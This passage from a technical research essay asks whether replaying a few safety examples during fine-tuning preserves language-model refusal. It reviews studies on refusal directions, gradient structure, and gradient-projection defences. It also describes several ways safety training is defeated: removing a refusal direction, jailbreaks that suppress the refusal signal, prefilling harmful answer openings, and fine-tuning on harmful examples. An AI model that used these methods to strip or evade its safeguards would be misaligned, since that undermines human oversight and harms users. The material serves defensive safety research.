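A few examples can protect all refusal behaviour only if the kernel's effective dimension is small. The best-known evidence that refusal is simple comes from measurements of activations, not of this dimension.

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing a single refusal direction stopped most refusals in a test on 100 harmful instructions. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that there is only one such direction. They looked for cones, which are sets of directions formed by adding a few perpendicular directions in any non-negative amounts, and tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions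 controlled refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal in place.

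These results are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, since removing any one of several directions might be enough to stop refusal. For replay, it hardly matters whether the number is one or five. **Low dimension in the activations is not the same as low effective dimension of the kernel.**

A single layer shows why. Let h(x) be the layer's input for prompt x, W its weight matrix, and v a refusal direction of length 1 in its output. If the refusal score is f(x) = v·Wh(x), its gradient with respect to W is the matrix v h(x)ᵀ, and the kernel is

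k(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′).

Refusal uses one direction, v, but the effective dimension depends on how much the inputs h(x) vary. If 1,000 harmful prompts had perpendicular inputs, replaying 999 of them would not protect the last one.

Measurements of gradients come closer to the kernel, though sometimes only slightly. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) computed the gradient of the loss on safety examples for each of the model's weight matrices, then split each gradient matrix into its singular directions. The table gives the share of the gradient's squared size in the ten largest directions.

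| Model | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 32% | 40% |

Safety gradients are clearly more concentrated, but different safety prompts don't necessarily have similar gradients. In the one-layer example, every gradient v h(x)ᵀ has exactly one singular direction, however different the prompts are. Short length may also contribute to the concentration. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one such product per token, so a short request with a short refusal can't have many singular directions.

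Zhang, Ma and colleagues also found that the main directions from one safety example overlapped by more than 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, with those from a whole batch. They compared only the output side of the gradients, which is v in the one-layer model. In that model, the overlap would be 1 for any two prompts, even if their kernel value were zero.

They built a defence on this finding, and it works well with a single safety example. When a task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, the defence removes the part of the task gradient that lies along about ten output directions in each matrix. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this blocks about 41,000 directions of movement. A replayed prompt adds only one condition on the refusal score, so the defence's success doesn't show that one replayed example would be enough.

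Springer and colleagues made the most relevant measurement, computing the Fisher matrix for 100 safe answers from BeaverTails. This matrix averages the product of each example's gradient with itself. Its non-zero eigenvalues equal those of the examples' kernel table up to a scale factor, so they bear on the effective dimension. The eigenvalues fell steeply in each part of the model the researchers examined.

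That is encouraging, but 100 examples can never give more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so thousands of varied harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, might need many more directions. The measurement also uses the probability of whole answers, many of which may not be refusals. The evidence mildly supports a small effective dimension for ordinary harmful requests, but there is no evidence for unusual ones.

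### Can one model keep both behaviours?

A single model that does well on both safety and the downstream task is enough to show that the two are jointly realisable, at least approximately.

Several measurements of what the theory assumes come from the defence of Zhang, Ma and colleagues. The table compares this defence with plain fine-tuning after five passes over training data on school mathematics or database queries.

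| Model and task | ASR before | ASR, plain | ASR, defence | Task score, plain | Task score, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 12.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
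| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 12.1% | 21.8% | 1.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Task scores fell by at most half a point. Surprisingly, the attack success rate (ASR) ended below its starting value, even though the method never trains on the safety loss. Zhang, Ma and colleagues attribute this to task gradients that happened to point in a direction that improves safety. These models may also refuse harmless prompts more often, but the main results don't include an over-refusal rate. The paper gives two values for Qwen after plain fine-tuning on code, 21.8% and 27.0%.

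The same researchers measured the cosine between safety and task gradients during fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B. It was strongly negative for harmful data. For mathematics and code, it fluctuated around zero and was negative more often than positive. A negative cosine doesn't mean the tasks are incompatible. In the earlier example with three weights, training on the new task damaged the old one even though a single setting of the weights solved both.

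Results from another defence are less uniform. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) penalised changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens of each task answer. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on conversation summaries, the penalty cut the ASR from 23.4% to 3.2% and the task score from 51.7% to 50.1%. On school mathematics, it cut Llama's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, but Gemma-7B's accuracy did not fall on the same problems. The penalty also makes it harder for a model to learn how the new answers begin, so Llama's loss may not come from a conflict with refusal.

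*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) provides the strongest contrary evidence. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues compared the weights of five Llama and Qwen models before and after safety training and extracted the main directions of change. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update along those directions. Both harmfulness and accuracy in mathematics fell. Removing the safety directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, without reducing harmfulness any faster.

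Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, but their method deletes parts of a finished update, so the remaining weights cannot adjust. Zhang, Ma and colleagues instead remove the conflicting parts at every training step, which lets training find another route to the same task score. A model that is both safe and good at the task can therefore exist even if removing a fixed set of directions from a finished update cannot produce it.

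For harmless tasks, then, the evidence supports joint realisability, but it counts against the theory's prediction that replay will eventually repair the damage if training continues. Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on code for up to 20 passes, with and without safety examples in the mixture.

| Passes | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, data mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.5% | 20.0% |
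| 10 | 36.4% | 28.0% |
| 20 | 45.0% | 38.5% |

Mixing helped at every stage, but the attack success rate kept rising. One possible explanation comes from the kernel bound, which allows more damage at other prompts as the update gets longer. Under log loss, the update can keep growing even while the model refuses every replayed prompt.

### Is the lost behaviour a shallow habit?

Qi, Panda and colleagues call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They showed that such a change could prevent most harmful answers by testing models that had no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

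They then compared safety-trained models with the same models before safety training, one token at a time, on a set of harmful answers. The models' probabilities differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. An attacker can exploit this by writing the start of the answer. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

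Fine-tuning on harmful examples most strongly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such examples and found the largest gradients at those tokens. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens, the final ASR was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This supports using the log-odds of opening with a refusal as the output f(x) in a kernel model.

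However, how shallow a model's safety behaviour is depends on its training. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the same chat model further on ordinary instructions and 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged safety training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as standard training, and 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. Replaying only ordinary refusals might preserve just the opening of such a model's safe answers. To keep the deeper protection, a developer would probably have to include some examples in which the answer recovers from a harmful start.

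The clearest sign that the loss is shallow is that Zheng and colleagues repaired Llama-2-7B-Chat with ten refusals. They call such a loss spurious forgetting because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes the related point that accuracy at a single moment can't show whether training erased knowledge or only hid it. Fast recovery is better evidence that the knowledge survived, though a convincing test would also measure over-refusal. The results with untrained models suggest that some of the surviving knowledge came from pretraining rather than safety training.

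For direct requests, the evidence supports the view that replay maintains refusal behaviour the model already has. The repair is also better evidence about effective dimension than the gradient measurements are, because in a kernel model ten prompts can restore refusal on hundreds of others only if they share most of the directions that affect refusal. Zheng and colleagues tested plain harmful requests, so their result doesn't extend to prompts that look more like the downstream task, where Lyu and colleagues found much weaker protection.
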